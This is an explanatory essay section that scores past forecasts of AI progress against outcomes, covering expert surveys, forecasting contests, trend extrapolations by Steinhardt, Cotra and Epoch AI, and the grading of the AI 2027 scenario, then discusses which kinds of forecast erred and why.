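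By 2023, nine of the 2022 group's forecasts had proved too pessimistic and none too optimistic, but this is partly an accident of timing. The earliest median date the group gave for any task was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too optimistic. Even so, AI did eight of the nine tasks so early that the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of it. With 32 well-calibrated forecasts, that should happen about three times at most. The group clearly underestimated the pace of progress, but a count taken after one year exaggerates by how much.

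The 2016 researchers also got the order of some tasks badly wrong. They expected robots to fold laundry about 45 years before AI proved publishable theorems, but AI proved the theorems first. Erdil's reasoning from evolution and training data, which put abstract mathematics early and dexterous work late, would have given them a better forecast here than their own sense of what was hard.

### Forecasting contests

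In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants gave probabilities for the best score on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark for accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
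|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9%. On the logistic curve, the forecasters expected models to gain 0.7 units of ability in the first year, but models gained 2.6. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt.

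Google's Minerva model achieved the 50.3%, and Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts were due to be scored. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. A single deadline is a poor way to judge forecasts of something that moves in jumps. Even so, the contestants should have allowed for a jump, and they gave this one almost no chance.

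The next month Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He looked at the overall trend, then listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how much each would add. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. When making his estimates, he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data too. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would have given 74.2%.

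The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity or "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-term questions. They were rewarded for both accurate forecasts and good arguments. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

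Expertise helped less on the tournament's other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. But the superforecasters were noticeably slower to expect progress in AI. In the first round, they gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. The best score passed 55% in 2023.

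By autumn 2025 people were also forecasting when AI would match superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver said ten to fifteen years and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own test, slightly sooner than even Cowen had forecast.

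### Forecasts from measured trends

By 2025 forecasters had several years of scores to extrapolate, and their results improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, who predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%). They were too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use (60%, actual 72.6%), and on Cybench, a set of security problems (62%, actual 82%). Epoch AI thinks the Cybench error arose partly because respondents reasoned that the problems were hard instead of extending the trend.

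The survey's respondents forecast revenue less accurately than benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated from twofold or threefold annual growth, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Some of the gap came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

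Cotra withdrew her forecast for 2026 after about a month because of one new measurement. On 14 January, when the record time horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised the figure slightly in case progress had sped up. METR then estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra changed her guess to more than 100 hours.

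The November results, about one work week, suggest that she overcorrected. If the true figure is 40 hours, her first forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her second was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. Both factors are imprecise because METR had changed its tasks by then. She had good reason to revise the forecast, since the February estimate of 12 hours was well ahead of the trend. But that estimate was very uncertain, and a single noisy data point can change an extrapolation substantially.

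### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), puts progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted.

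The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace according to the group's underlying model, or 0.66 times according to the graph it first published, which contained an error.

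The group's later forecasts moved in both directions. In December 2025 its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). Marcus had already written in November, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that human-level AI was not coming in 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, had moved his median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

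Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again after METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated from the report that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by then at under 4%. The forecasters all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. thezvi thinks many such revisions were overdue, since much of the evidence had been public for months. He also notes that when progress is accelerating, a small error in estimating the acceleration can produce a large error in the predicted date.

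Naam extends his criticism of benchmarks to the AI 2027 scenario, which he thinks greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that agents can handle. Progress can therefore be ahead of the scenario's schedule on research speed and far behind it on everyday reliability.

### Do trends make the errors smaller?

Dividing the expected wait by the actual wait lets us compare forecasts about very different things. The table gives this ratio for some of the forecasts above and for two earlier ones about Go.

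| Forecast | Method | Expected wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: chess champion | Unaided judgement | 10 years | 40 years | 4 times too fast |
| Good, 1962: machine that takes over science | Difficulty estimate | 16 years | More than 64 years | Over 4 times too fast |
| Hut, 1997: winning at Go | Snapshot | 100 years | 19 years | 5 times too slow |
| Coulom, 2014: even match at Go | Informal trend | 10 years | 2 years | 5 times too slow |
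| AI researchers, 2016: publishable theorem | Unaided judgement | 50 years | 10 years | 5 times too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold | Mostly judgement | 13 years | 3 years | 4 times too slow |
| AI 2027, 2025: measurable progress | Measured trends and a model | 12 months | 18 months | 1.5 times too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour horizon | Measured trend | 11 months | About 7 months | 1.5 times too slow |

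The actual wait for Cotra's forecast is an estimate that relies on the horizon having grown steadily between METR's measurements. Even allowing for that, the two forecasts based on measured trends were much closer than the rest. They also looked only about a year ahead, which left little time for the causes of the trends to change. Such forecasts may be less reliable over longer periods, since Hanson also used a trend in his survey and may have been off by centuries. Coulom's error about Go was as large as Hut's in proportion to the wait.

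A fairer test would compare methods on the same question over the same period. Steinhardt's second round comes closest. In that round, the people who studied the trend and the sources of improvement beat Hypermind's forecasters on MMLU. But this was one benchmark in one year, and Steinhardt ranked his own forecasts.

Past forecasts have erred in both directions. Those made in the 1960s mostly expected progress too early. Since about 2012, forecasts about language and mathematics have mostly expected it too late, while those about laundry and driverless cars have expected it too early. Forecasts about the use of AI, such as Hinton's about radiologists and those of AI companies' revenue, have had errors of their own. A forecaster who corrects for the previous generation's mistakes by adding or subtracting years could easily make the new forecast worse. Many of the bad forecasts assumed a pace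 that nobody had measured, or kept using a measured pace after it had changed.

### Which forecasts get scored

Comparisons of forecasts with outcomes leave out most forecasts, because their outcomes are not yet known. Only 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, and those were the short-term ones. Acemoglu's forecast for the economy cannot be scored until 2034. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Three were on track, one was wrong, and four were still open or too early to grade.

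A forecast can be shown to be too slow as soon as the event happens early, but it can be shown to be too optimistic only after its date has passed. The 2022 researcher survey was an extreme case of this bias, which also affects the table above. The table includes a theorem expected in 2066, but it cannot yet include a task expected in 2066 that will take until 2100. Recent forecasts with distant dates will therefore look too slow on average, at least for a while.

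The old forecasts that people remember are also a biased sample. Muehlhauser found that, in a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one writer in 2011 and 2012. Sceptical scientists may have had less reason to write down forecasts. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* adds that people who forecast AI have often chosen to spend their lives on it, which may make them optimistic, and that exciting claims are more likely to be published and remembered.

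The accuracy of a forecast's earliest predictions may be weak evidence about the rest. The early predictions in the AI 2027 scenario were mostly straightforward extrapolations of benchmark scores, according to a comment reported on the wiki page *AI 2027*. The later ones depend on a disputed theory of how fast AI can improve itself, and they are not yet due.
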